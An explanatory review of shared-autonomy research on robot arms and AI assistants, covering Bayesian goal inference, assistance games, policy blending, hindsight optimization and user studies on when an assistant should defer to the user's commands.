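# Following the user's intent or taking the best action: what shared-autonomy experiments say about when an AI assistant should defer

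## What an assistant can aim at: the user's input, next action, goal or best outcome

In shared autonomy, a person's input and a machine's own control jointly determine what a device does. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) lists applications including robot arms and wheelchairs for disabled users, robots operated from a distance, and surgical systems that reduce the operator's fatigue. Much of the need arises because a robot hand can move along three axes and turn about three more, while an ordinary joystick covers only two or three of these at once. Under direct teleoperation, in which the user moves the robot without assistance, a person may have to switch back and forth between control modes to reach for a glass. A machine can take over part of that work, but its designer has to decide what the help should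 aim at. Designers of software that completes a programmer's code or acts on a typed request face the same question.

Suppose a person is steering a robot arm toward a table with two cups. Cup A, on the left, holds water, and cup B, on the right, holds coffee. The person wants the water, but their grip is unsteady and they push the joystick too far to the right, toward the gap between the cups.

### Four policies for one push

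A policy is a rule that takes what a machine has observed so far and returns its next action. The simplest policy here is direct teleoperation, which executes the user's input. If the joystick points at the gap, the hand goes to the gap, so every error of aim is reproduced. But direct teleoperation needs no model of the person, so if they want neither cup and are reaching for a sugar bowl that the designer never thought of, the arm still goes where they point it.

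An assistant can instead execute the predicted next action, which is what it expects the person to do if left alone. If recordings of a person's earlier reaches show a drift to the right and a late correction, an accurate predictor trained on them will reproduce both. Averaging over many reaches can cancel random shaking, but a habitual error remains because it is predictable. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of code-completion tools such as GitHub Copilot. They argue that an assistant should complement the user's actions, and that merely predicting or replacing those actions misses the collaborative part of the job.

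Pursuing the inferred goal means estimating which cup the person wants and moving toward it, so the help depends on how accurate the estimate is. If the estimate favors A, the arm redirects the faulty push to the left, correcting the error, but if it favors B, the arm redirects the push to the right and moves the hand to the coffee.

The remaining policy follows the machine's own optimal plan, the action that scores best on a stated objective. That action depends on whose objective it is. If a designer asks for the fastest grasp of any cup, the arm takes the nearer one. If a clinic wants its patients off caffeine, the arm always fetches water, which suits this user today only by coincidence. If the objective is the user's own, the machine has to infer what the user wants and also needs a description of the user's costs. Javdani and colleagues set the robot's cost equal to the user's modeled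 cost, but they wrote that cost function by hand. It charges a constant amount per step while the robot hand is far from its target, and an amount that shrinks with distance once the hand is close, because they had noticed that users move fast at first and slow down to line up the grasp. They concede that better cost functions exist, so a working system that pursues the user's objective still relies partly on a designer's guess about what that objective is.

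All four policies produce nearly the same motion when the person steers straight at cup A, the assistant correctly infers A, and the designer's objective matches the user's. They differ only when there are errors, ambiguous inputs or conflicting objectives, so only those cases can show when an assistant should defer. To defer is to carry out the user's input, or leave the decision to the user, even though the assistant's own estimate favors something else. Many systems also mix the policies. The rule that sets how much of the final command comes from the user and how much from the assistant is called arbitration. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) expresses it as a number from 0 for direct teleoperation to 1 for full autonomy.

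### Inferring a goal from joystick pushes

In goal inference, the state is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of the robot hand and the cups. An action is what the user or the assistant does in that state, such as a joystick push by the user or a velocity command by the assistant. Each step has a cost, such as the time it takes, and the cost-to-go is the expected cost remaining before the hand reaches a given goal. The belief is the probability the assistant assigns to each of the user's possible goals.

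Suppose the hand starts six pushes away from either cup. A push toward cup A leaves five more to reach it, for a total of six, the lowest possible. If the person wanted cup B, the same push would bring the hand no closer, so the total would be seven, one more than if they wanted A.

The standard model of the user turns such differences into probabilities. It treats people as noisily rational: they usually choose cheap actions, sometimes choose costly ones, and the probability of an input falls exponentially with its extra cost for the goal they have in mind. In symbols,

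P(u | x, g) = exp(−β × [Q(x, u, g) − V(x, g)]) / Z

Here u is the push, x the state and g the goal. V is the lowest cost-to-go from x, and Q is the total cost if the person makes push u now and acts well afterwards, so the bracket gives the extra cost of that push. Z makes the probabilities of all possible pushes add up to one. β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 all pushes are equally likely, and as β grows without limit, the probability that the person picks a best action approaches one.

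This formula is older than assistive robotics. *LESS is More* (2020) traces it to Luce and Shepard's work in mathematical psychology, which modeled choices among discrete options. Engineers still use it. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues apply it to a robot arm that must infer whether a joystick user wants a tissue or a cup. They reward each push for how much closer it brings the arm to the goal, minus a penalty for effort. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) scores a push by how far it departs from the best input for each goal, including the angle between the push and the straight line to that goal.

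Bayes' rule then updates the belief. The assistant multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability of the observed push under that goal, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new belief in A = old belief in A × P(u | x, A) / [old belief in A × P(u | x, A) + old belief in B × P(u | x, B)]

This example starts from even odds with β = 1. It also treats Z as the same for both cups, which is reasonable because the scene is symmetric. The first push toward A has relative weight 1 if A is the goal and e⁻¹, about 0.37, if B is. The belief in A becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37), or 0.73. Each further push toward A with the same one-unit difference multiplies the odds of A by another 2.72.

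| Pushes toward A | Belief in A, even prior, β = 1 | Belief in A, prior of 0.2, β = 1 | Belief in A, even prior, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

An assistant can draw quite different conclusions from the same three pushes, depending on what it assumed beforehand about the cups and the person's reliability. A predict-then-act system starts to help only once its confidence in one goal passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and an even prior, it would start helping after the third push. With a prior of 0.2, it would still be waiting. Hindsight optimization avoids the threshold by weighing the cost of each action over all the goals at once.

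This inference can go wrong in several ways. For example, if the assistant moves the hand toward A and then counts that movement as a sign that the user wants A, it becomes more confident without any new evidence from the user. Javdani and colleagues prevent this circularity by updating the belief only from the user's inputs, not from motion the robot adds.

Habitual error is harder to deal with. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways that random noise does not describe. In the cup scene, imagine a joystick that pulls to the right, so that each push intended for A scores one unit better as a move toward B. After three pushes the assistant holds 0.95 belief in B, because it has treated one repeated fault as three independent pieces of evidence. This is misspecification, which means that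 the model of the user leaves out their true goal or misdescribes how they behave. Adding a list of known biases to the model would help with those biases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a designer may miss important ones. Learning the biases from data is also difficult because the same behavior can fit very different combinations of goals and errors, including the absurd one in which people act to defeat their own preferences.

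Even a perfectly rational user can be unable to stop an assistant from pursuing the wrong goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot knows only that the person wants one of two shapes. With two blocks down, the person can put the next one at the side or on top. Only the side placement suits the first shape, but both placements suit the second equally well, so a perfectly rational builder of the second shape would choose the side half the time. Seeing a side placement therefore doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot's prior for that shape is b, its new belief is 2b / (1 + b), which stays under one half for any b below one third. The robot then finishes the second shape, and it would do so with even more confidence if the person had put the block on top. A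 person who wants the first shape therefore has no move that prevents the mistake, and raising β does not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational person. A robot that only executed the person's instructions could not fail in this way.

### The assistance game

The user model above describes only one of the two parties in the block example, while an assistance game describes both. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game in which a person and a machine earn the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what that reward depends on.

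| Element | General definition | In the cup scene |
|---|---|---|
| Players | A human and an assistant | The person and the arm's controller |
| States | The situations of the world, which both players observe | Positions of the robot hand and the cups |
| Actions | One set for each player | Joystick pushes; velocity commands |
| Hidden reward parameters, θ | Facts that determine what is rewarding; only the human observes them | Which cup the person wants |
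| Shared reward | One number per step, the same for both players, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | Minus the cost of the step, given the wanted cup |
| Prior | Probabilities of the starting state and of θ, known to both players | Even odds on A and B |
| Two policies | The human's may use θ; the assistant's may use only the history of states and actions | How the person pushes; how the controller responds |

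A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. The two policies receive a single score, the expected discounted sum of the shared reward.

Shared autonomy with a hidden goal simplifies this game in two ways. The parameter θ only names a goal, and the human follows a fixed policy, pushing the joystick in the noisily rational way without considering what the arm will do. The assistant is then the only decision-maker, and it doesn't know the goal. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already formalized this problem as a hidden-goal Markov decision process, using Bayes' rule over goals and starting from the same exponential user model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it is a special case of their game. Laidlaw and colleagues credit both groups with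 introducing assistance games, and count earlier shared-autonomy work by Javdani's group among the small examples of such games. Javdani's robot sees each push before it acts, while the players in the 2016 game move simultaneously, but this difference doesn't affect the argument so far.

The fixed habit leaves out teaching. A person who knows that the arm is trying to identify a goal can exaggerate a movement to make the goal clearer. Suppose a push well to the left of cup A wastes half a unit if A is the goal and three units if B is. That push raises the belief in A from 0.50 to 0.92 by the formula above with β = 1, whereas the efficient push raised it only to 0.73. Half a unit may be worth wasting to get help sooner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as though no robot were present is not always the best a person can do in these games, even when the robot expects that behavior.

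A robot can also interpret the person's actions as deliberate signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this frees the person from the trap in a certain class of games that includes their blocks example, because one well-chosen move identifies the goal whatever the robot believed beforehand. But real users may not be signaling at all, and other researchers have argued that such a robot is more sensitive to mistakes in its model of the user. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it is at least more responsive to what the person does. That is an advantage for someone who wants to stay in charge, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a responsive robot can still misread an accidental push.

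The assistance game leaves open which of the four policies the assistant should follow. Given a fixed model of the human, the best policy is the one that earns the highest expected shared reward, and the assistant may do nothing if that is best. Fern and colleagues include a "noop" action and observe that their method will often favor it when the goal is very unclear, since it at least does no harm to the user's progress. Because the assistant defers only when the calculation favors it, errors in the calculation can make it defer too much or too little. A separate body of theory covers how often an assistant should obey an order that conflicts with its own estimate. The assistance game also assumes that people know what they want from the beginning. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops that assumption and studies how to help a person who is still learning which options are rewarding.

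*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to an assistant built on a language model, since the assistant need not be a robot. The actions now include requests, questions, answers and corrections, and θ is an intent written in ordinary language. The reward subtracts the user's effort in reading a question or writing a reply. Unlike the two cups, the possible intents can't all be listed, so a language model proposes a handful and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. These scores approximate the belief defined by Bayes' rule.

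### What counts as good help

If the arm corrects the faulty push and delivers the water, how well it helped depends on whether an investigator measures task performance by success, time or effort. Success is whether the hand grasped the right cup, and time is how long that took. Effort can mean the amount of joystick input, the number of mode switches or clicks, or the mental load of the task. One can be low while another is high, since a person who watches anxiously while the arm does everything has pushed very little and may still be tired.

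A separate question is how much control the user feels, which psychologists call the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues describe two ways to measure it. Researchers can ask people directly in a survey, or they can ask them to estimate the delay between their input and a movement, because people tend to report a shorter delay when they caused the movement themselves. According to one leading theory, the sense of agency drops when the outcome of an action visibly differs from what the person expected. Collier and colleagues therefore propose the angle between the user's command and the command the robot executes as a rough measure that a robot could compute as it moves. In the cup scene, this angle is the size of the correction, so an arm scores worse the more it corrects the user's aim. However, the person may judge their control more by which cup arrives than by the path of the hand,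 in which case the angle would overstate the loss of control.

A stated preference is what people say they prefer, such as an assisted robot arm over a plain one. Economists contrast it with revealed preference, which they infer from people's choices, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a long record of the two disagreeing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cautions that a reported preference between AI responses may help explain how a person saw a response but be much less useful for predicting what that person will choose next. The same caution applies to questionnaires given after robot trials.

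Acceptance is narrower still, since it records only whether a person took a suggestion when it appeared. In one of the models of Fern and colleagues, the assistant offers a helper action at each step, such as opening a door or proposing a shortcut to a folder. The user takes it if it suits the goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. The assistant's only reward is the number of offers the user accepts, and they remark that each offer in effect predicts the user's next action. Rewarding acceptance therefore favors an assistant that offers what the person was about to do anyway. Acceptance may be a poor measure of how much work the suggestion saved, or of whether the person was heading for the right cup.

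All of these measures are taken during the task or shortly after it. Endorsement after reflection is whether the person still supports what happened when they look back later, perhaps with different preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a course of events is still supported by the preferences the person has at the end of a chosen period. The result can depend on how long that period is. Someone relearning to use a weak arm may be glad that evening that the machine made it so easy to get the water, but wish a month later that it had left more of the reaching to them.

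## Mixing the user's command with the robot's: the policy-blending study

A controller can average the user's command and the robot's plan instead of choosing between them. Engineers had already built many devices that did something like this when Dragan and Srinivasa gave the idea a general form, which they called policy blending, in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012). They developed it further in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013).

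### From a prediction to a blended command

The robot first picks the single most probable goal. In a short summary of the method, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, score each goal G as follows:

score(G) = P(G) × exp(C\*(start → G) − [C(path so far) + C\*(here → G)])

P(G) is the prior probability of the goal, C(path so far) is the cost of the path the user has taken, and C\* is the cost of the lowest-cost path between two points. This applies the same noisily rational user model to a whole path instead of a single push. If the lowest-cost path to cup A costs 6, and the person has already spent 3 and still has at least 4 to go, their total is one unit above the minimum and the score for A falls by a factor of 2.72. The robot predicts the goal with the highest score.

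The robot then computes P, the command it would execute if it were heading for that goal alone. It also needs a measure of confidence. For their experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, used c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance from the user's arm pose to the predicted target and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. The last step is the blend itself:

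robot's action = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the user's input, and the arbitration function α sets the robot's share of the combined command. Suppose the person in the cup scene pushes the hand right at 2 centimeters per second, while the robot's command for cup A is 4 centimeters per second to the left. With α = 0.25, the hand moves right at 0.5 centimeters per second, and with α = 0.75, it moves left at 2.5.

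α can depend on anything the robot measures, such as the distance to an obstacle or a switch that the user flips. Dragan and Srinivasa propose basing it on how good the prediction is. A timid function raises α with confidence but levels off below 1, so the user never loses control entirely. An aggressive function gives the robot full control as soon as confidence passes a threshold. Suppose D is 50 centimeters, the timid α equals the confidence up to a ceiling of 0.6, and the aggressive threshold is 0.3. When the user's hand is 30 centimeters from the predicted cup, confidence is 0.4, so the timid robot supplies 40% of the command and the aggressive robot supplies all of it. At 10 centimeters, confidence is 0.8, but the timid robot supplies only 60%.

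Dragan and Srinivasa argue that earlier kinds of assistance are all policy blending with a particular α. In a takeover, the robot completes the grasp once the hand is close enough, so α jumps from 0 to 1. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) also describes takeover as blending with a step function. A virtual fixture is a software guide that keeps the hand near a set path. P points along the path, and α sets how firmly the guide holds the hand to it. A potential field is an artificial force that pulls the hand toward a goal or pushes it away from obstacles, and this force supplies P.

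But calling a method policy blending rules out very little, because in one dimension any command between the user's and the robot's is some blend of the two. The formula is more useful for designing experiments, because it gives the experimenter one quantity to vary.

### Eight students and a robot called HERB

In *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013), eight students controlled HERB, a robot with two seven-jointed arms on a Segway base, by moving their own arms in front of a system that tracked their skeletons. Two objects always stood on the table, and the student had to grasp the farther one.

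Besides how aggressively the robot helped, the experimenters varied how hard the task was and whether the robot's policy was correct. The target was well within reach in easy tasks and at the limit of the interface's reach in hard ones. The experimenters made the policy correct by telling the robot which object the student wanted, and wrong by having it predict whichever object was closest to the student's arm pose. This was the wrong object until the student's arm came closer to the other one. After three practice runs without help, each student did all four kinds of task with both timid and aggressive help.

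| Task | Faster mode | Preferred mode |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, robot right | About equal | Split evenly |
| Hard, robot right | Aggressive, for every student | Aggressive |
| Easy, robot wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard, robot wrong | Timid | Timid |

The average task took about 28 seconds. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and tasks with a wrong policy took 30.1 seconds longer than those with a right one. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower than timid help overall, but only because the robot was wrong in half the trials. Dragan and colleagues estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. At that rate, one aggressive mistake loses about as much time as five correct aggressive interventions save. The estimate is rough because it comes from eight people, and it would shift with the mix of easy and hard tasks.

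Students mostly preferred the faster mode, with a correlation of 0.66 between preference and speed. But on easy tasks where the robot was right, some chose the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. In the aggressive mode, some students followed the robot's motion without realizing that they were no longer steering. Students also said they stopped trusting the aggressive mode once they had seen the robot go wrong, because they couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was right this time.

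Dragan and colleagues conclude that arbitration has to depend on context, with α staying low when the robot is unsure, rising when the task is hard, and adapting to the person. But the experiment did not really test the advice about confidence. HERB's confidence measured only how near the student's arm was to the predicted object, so it could rise for the wrong object as easily as for the right one. Neither mode could detect its own bad predictions, and a robot with that ability might have avoided many of the problems caused by aggressive assistance.

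People can also make their goals easier to predict. In a follow-up, four novices practiced exaggerating their reach to one side while the robot showed them its predicted goal and the probability it assigned. Dragan and colleagues scored each prediction from −1, for a confident wrong prediction, to 1, for a confident right one. On HERB, whose arms don't move quite like a person's, practice raised the average score only from 0.19 to 0.27. For four other novices, who used a simulated robot with human proportions, the average rose from 0.21 to 0.42. People can therefore learn to teach the robot in the way assistance games allow for, but an awkward interface may prevent most of that teaching from reaching it.

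Earlier experiments on strong assistance had disagreed. *Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input* (You and Hauser, 2011) had 22 novices drag a simulated arm through clutter with a computer mouse, each using one of five control strategies. Those using a motion planner, which found paths around obstacles in real time, finished tasks twice as fast as those using any other strategy and rated the planner highly for cooperativeness and overall satisfaction. But people using the obstacle-avoiding strategies felt noticeably less in control than those using the two basic ones. In the same year, Kim and colleagues found that people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control despite its higher mental load.

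Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the disagreement to task difficulty, which they judge from how much time aggressive help saved in each experiment. This fits the HERB results, where students wanted strong help when they needed it. But the two earlier experiments also differed in who took part and what they were steering. Each of You and Hauser's participants also tried only one strategy, so their ratings, which show they were satisfied with strong help, are weaker evidence than if they had chosen it over weak help.

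### Two safe commands that average into a crash

Even when the robot has the right goal, blending its command with the user's can cause a collision. Suppose the goal is straight ahead, behind an obstacle. The user steers left (−1) and the robot steers right (+1). Either command alone would avoid the obstacle, but their average is 0, which leads straight into it.

Trautman made this objection in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) and argued that no choice of weights solves the problem. In the example, the blended command is 2α − 1. If the obstacle blocks every heading between −0.5 and 0.5, any α between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a crash. A smaller α gives the user little help, and a larger one overrides a choice that was already safe. Timid arbitration did much better when HERB was wrong, but it is riskier here because it settles on intermediate values of α, which aggressive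 arbitration skips.

Trautman's alternative is to consider several possible routes for both the user and the robot, and to choose the combination that is most probable overall. In a simplified version of the example, the user is heading left, and the robot gives the right-hand route a weight of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4. Each weight is multiplied by an agreement factor, exp(−(h − f)² / 2γ), where h is the user's heading, f is the robot's, and γ sets how much disagreement is tolerable. If γ = 1 and the left and right headings differ by 2, the right-hand route scores 0.6 × e⁻², or about 0.08, while the left-hand route stays at 0.4. The robot therefore goes left with the user, although it would have gone right on its own.

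Trautman also objects that blending can count the same evidence twice. The user's input helps select the goal the robot uses to compute P, and then enters the average again as U. He sees no statistically sound way to correct the weights for this.

Defenders of blending can answer some of these criticisms. Trautman himself proves that blending is optimal when the user and the robot each have only one plausible route. Many reaches across an open table may meet that condition, though he considers such cases the exception. He also acknowledges running no experiments. The most obvious fix for blending is a safeguard that ignores unsafe commands from the user. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues against this with a thought experiment in which a crowd stands between a robot and a service elevator. The operator hears that the crowd's own elevator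 is arriving, knows the way will soon clear, and steers straight ahead. The safeguard discards the command because people are in the way, and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the crowd.

A safeguard can also act after the blend. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, accept that averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. They still average the commands, but then use a filter to find joint movements that follow the average closely while avoiding obstacles. They also lower α as the user's and the robot's targets move apart. In the obstacle example, that would let the user go left, but with less help from the robot.

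Ten people tested the system in virtual reality by moving three cubes through clutter. Without the filter, blending tended to increase collisions. Adding the filter reduced them, but participants had the fewest collisions when they used the filter without blending. Participants split into two groups, one that preferred direct teleoperation and one that preferred blending with the filter. A combined score of workload, control and safety did not differ significantly between the versions. The filter may well be worth having, but this small study gives little reason to think that blending made the system safer.

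### VOSA: blending with goals found by camera

Hindsight optimization was later faster than blending in an experiment by Javdani and colleagues, and other researchers have let users set the blend themselves. Engineers still build systems that predict a goal and then arbitrate between the user's command and the robot's. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blends a person's teleoperation with a pretrained vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and written instructions into robot movements.

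Most such systems also need a list of possible goals in advance, a weakness that Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) address in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*. Their system, Vision-Only Shared Autonomy (VOSA), finds objects with a camera on the robot's wrist and treats the center of each as a possible goal. Its confidence in a goal is 0.3 times the agreement between the user's command and the direction of that goal, plus 0.7 times a term that grows as the hand gets closer. The robot assists toward the goal with the highest confidence, and α rises with that confidence to a maximum of 0.8. Because the robot's own movement also brings the hand closer, it can raise VOSA's confidence in the goal the robot is already moving toward, which is the circularity that Javdani and colleagues avoided.

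Eighteen people used a joystick to complete three tasks with direct teleoperation, with VOSA, and with a version of the same blending that used a list of object positions. When they moved two objects onto pedestals and the list was accurate, VOSA was significantly faster than direct teleoperation, needed much less joystick input, and performed nearly as well as the version with the list. Yet preferences were split almost evenly among the three methods, much as they had been on HERB's easy tasks.

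In another task, the target stood behind two other objects, and the experimenters left it off the list. The list-based robot kept pulling toward the two objects it had positions for, and one participant complained that it was "stuck in an infinite loop". Direct teleoperation worked better than list-based assistance here. Average frustration was 5.3 out of 7 with the list-based robot, 2.1 with VOSA and 1.6 with direct teleoperation. Nobody preferred the list-based version, most people preferred VOSA, and 38% preferred no assistance. Belsare and colleagues say participants were able to succeed at all because the cap on α always left them some control. Pushing against the robot would also have helped, because it lowered the agreement term and therefore the robot's confidence.

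The last task was to shelve drinks while another person kept unloading more onto the table. VOSA and the list-based version were both faster than direct teleoperation, but VOSA had no significant advantage over the list in time or input. Participants still rated VOSA as more helpful and better at recognizing the task, and a majority preferred it.

Three of the eighteen participants preferred direct teleoperation in every task, including the one where the assistance had an accurate list of goals. Their average trust rating was 6.0 out of 7 for direct teleoperation and 4.0 for VOSA. They also used more joystick input than the average participant, even though the training had encouraged everyone to trust the robot when it was on course.

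## Helping before the goal is known: the grasping and feeding studies

A blending robot picks one goal and scales its help to its confidence in that goal. On a cluttered table, its confidence may stay low until the hand has nearly arrived, so the person does most of the reaching alone. But some movements help no matter which goal the person has. If the person might want either of two cups at the far edge of the table, the arm has to cross the table either way. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) presents a controller that makes such movements before it can tell which goal is right.

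### Planning for every goal at once

Javdani and colleagues treat the goal as a hidden part of the state. The standard model for planning with a hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Solving a POMDP gives a rule that picks the action with the lowest expected cost-to-go for every possible belief about the state.

Finding that rule exactly takes far too long for an arm that must respond to a joystick, because the calculation has to cover every belief the robot might later hold and how each action would change what it learns. Javdani (2017) reports in *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* that even approximate solvers took several seconds to choose one action when the actions were continuous, as velocities are. His own system chose 50 actions a second.

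It reached that speed through hindsight optimization. The robot works out the cost-to-go for each goal separately, as if it knew that goal to be the right one, and then averages the results using its belief as the weights. With two cups:

Q(b, a, u) = b(A) × Q_A(x, a, u) + b(B) × Q_B(x, a, u)

Here b(A) is the robot's belief that the user wants cup A, a is the robot's action, u is the user's input and x is the state. Q_A is the cost of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible for cup A. Computing each Q is an ordinary planning problem with a known goal, which a computer can solve quickly. The robot favors the action with the lowest average cost.

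This shortcut reverses the order of two operations. The exact problem is to find a single plan whose average cost over the goals is as low as possible. Hindsight optimization finds the cheapest plan for each goal and averages those minimum costs, which can never come out higher:

average over goals of (lowest cost for that goal) ≤ lowest over plans of (average cost over goals)

Suppose the hand is six steps from each cup and the cups are six steps apart. A robot that gets no further input has to try one cup first. It takes 6 steps if it guesses right and 12 if it guesses wrong, so at even odds it takes 9 on average. Hindsight optimization estimates 6, because it assumes the robot will learn the true goal at the next step. This estimate is too optimistic, but that does little harm if the person keeps steering, because the steering gives the robot more information.

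The robot's cost function also penalizes departures from the user's command. The resulting motion is the user's command plus a correction that pulls toward each goal in proportion to the robot's belief that it is the user's goal. If the hand is directly between the two cups, the pulls are opposite and cancel at even odds. With a belief of 0.73 in A, a pull of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 to the left remains, so from this position the robot behaves much like a blending robot whose share of control rises with its confidence. If the hand is farther back, each pull might point 0.8 forward and 0.6 to one side. The sideways parts cancel at even odds, but the forward part stays at 0.8 whatever the belief.

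A goal can be reached in several ways. In one illustration, Javdani and colleagues show a ball with 16 possible grasps. They prove that, when motion is predictable, the ball's cost-to-go equals the lowest cost-to-go among its grasps. The robot can therefore plan for each grasp separately, which keeps the calculation fast.

### When a shared step beats a guess

Return to the person who wants water from cup A and whose pushes, with even odds at the start and β = 1, raise the belief in A to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Suppose the robot can take a step that is useful for both cups and saves 2 units of cost. It can also take a step toward A, which saves 3 units if A is right and costs 3 if it is wrong. With belief b in A, the expected saving from the step toward A is

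3b − 3(1 − b) = 6b − 3

This exceeds 2 only when b is above 5/6, or about 0.83.

| Pushes toward A | Belief in A | Expected saving, step toward A | Saving, common step | Hindsight optimization | Predict-then-act, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | Common step | Waits |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 2 | Common step | Waits |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 2 | Toward A | Waits |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.7 | 2 | Toward A | Toward A |

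If the robot moves once after each push, it has saved 5 units by the third push, when the predict-then-act system begins to help. If the person wanted B all along, the robot has lost 1 unit, because the common step made up for most of the mistake.

The designer of a predict-then-act system has to pick a threshold, and 0.9 is as arbitrary as any other. In hindsight optimization, the switching point of 0.83 follows from the costs and changes with them. If the common step saved nothing, the robot would head for A as soon as the belief passed one half, a much lower threshold than most designers would choose. The penalty for departing from the user's command makes the robot somewhat more cautious, but a robot that acts on expected costs isn't always more cautious than a predict-then-act system.

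The benefit of using the full belief also depends on how much the ideal assistance differs between goals. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* analyzes this mathematically for a robot that chooses only its share of the command. Suppose the ideal share is 0.3 for reaching a large glass and 0.9 for a small pill bottle, the loss is the square of the error, and the robot believes the goal is the glass with probability 0.6. If it plans for the glass alone, it chooses a share of 0.3, and its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6², or about 0.14. If it weights both goals by their probabilities, it chooses 0.54, and its expected loss falls to about 0.09. The two methods would perform equally well if both objects called for the same share. In the paper's experiments, when the goal was very uncertain, a system trained to use the whole belief finished 23% faster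 than systems that first predicted the goal and then assisted.

The same analysis concludes that a robot should take a smaller share of control as its uncertainty rises, which seems to contradict Javdani and colleagues. But the two results concern different problems. The first robot can only change how much weight it gives an expert's command, while the second can look for a movement that suits every goal. In the two-cup example, an uncertain robot has reason not to head for A, but it can keep crossing the table.

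### Where the belief comes from

A robot that moves before it is sure of the user's goal is especially at risk of treating its own motion as evidence for its guess. Many prediction methods save time by using only the hand's starting and current positions, as HERB's score for a whole path did. That is reasonable when the user caused all of the movement. But if the hand starts six steps from both cups and the robot alone moves it three steps toward cup A, without getting any closer to B, the path fits A perfectly and is three steps too long for B. The belief in A then rises from 0.50 to 0.95, just as it would if the user had pushed three times. The robot would then move toward A with more force, which would raise the belief further.

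Javdani and colleagues estimate the user's goal by multiplying the probabilities of the user's inputs, each calculated at the position where the user made it. The robot's own movements change that position but do not count as evidence about the goal. When a user in their grasping task gave no input, the arm drifted to the position with the lowest expected cost, and the goal probabilities did not change.

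The robot also never acts in order to learn the goal. It might discover the goal sooner if it held the hand at a point where pushes toward A and B would look very different. But it plans as if the goal will be revealed at the next step anyway, so by its calculation such a detour would only waste time. For the same reason, it never pauses to ask a question.

Javdani and colleagues regard the robot's not seeking information as an advantage for a joystick user, who supplies new information all the time. They expect that people would find it frustrating to be treated as an oracle, and such a robot will never resist a push just to see how the user responds. Connor Brooks and Dan Szafir took the opposite view. Their project, described in University of Colorado's *Shared Autonomy for Teleoperation*, added active learning to the robot's motion planning so that the operator's next inputs would reveal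 the goal sooner. The disagreement is largely about how much the user's ordinary inputs reveal, and an assistant whose user supplies little input may have to ask.

### Grasping: faster, but less liked

Ten people with experience in robotics tested the hindsight method against blending. They used two joysticks, one for horizontal movement and one for height, to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup from a table. After practicing, each person grasped each object once with each method, and half began with blending. The experimenters didn't explain the methods, but anyone could tell them apart immediately because only the hindsight robot started to help from its initial position.

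Participants were significantly faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021), and they noticed that they were faster. Yet they felt more in control with blending. Their average preference was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), with 4 as neutral. They rated blending 4.90 out of 7 for how much they would like to use it, and hindsight optimization 4.10. None of the differences in preference was statistically significant, so this study of ten people shows at most a leaning toward blending, but it does show that participants did not clearly prefer the system that made them faster.

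The comparison may overstate the benefit of planning for several goals. Both robots used the same method to predict the goal, but the blending robot measured its confidence by distance, as HERB had, and gave no help until the hand was near an object. Some of the time saved could therefore come from helping early rather than from how the robot weighed the goals. A blending robot with a better measure of confidence might have saved some of that time too.

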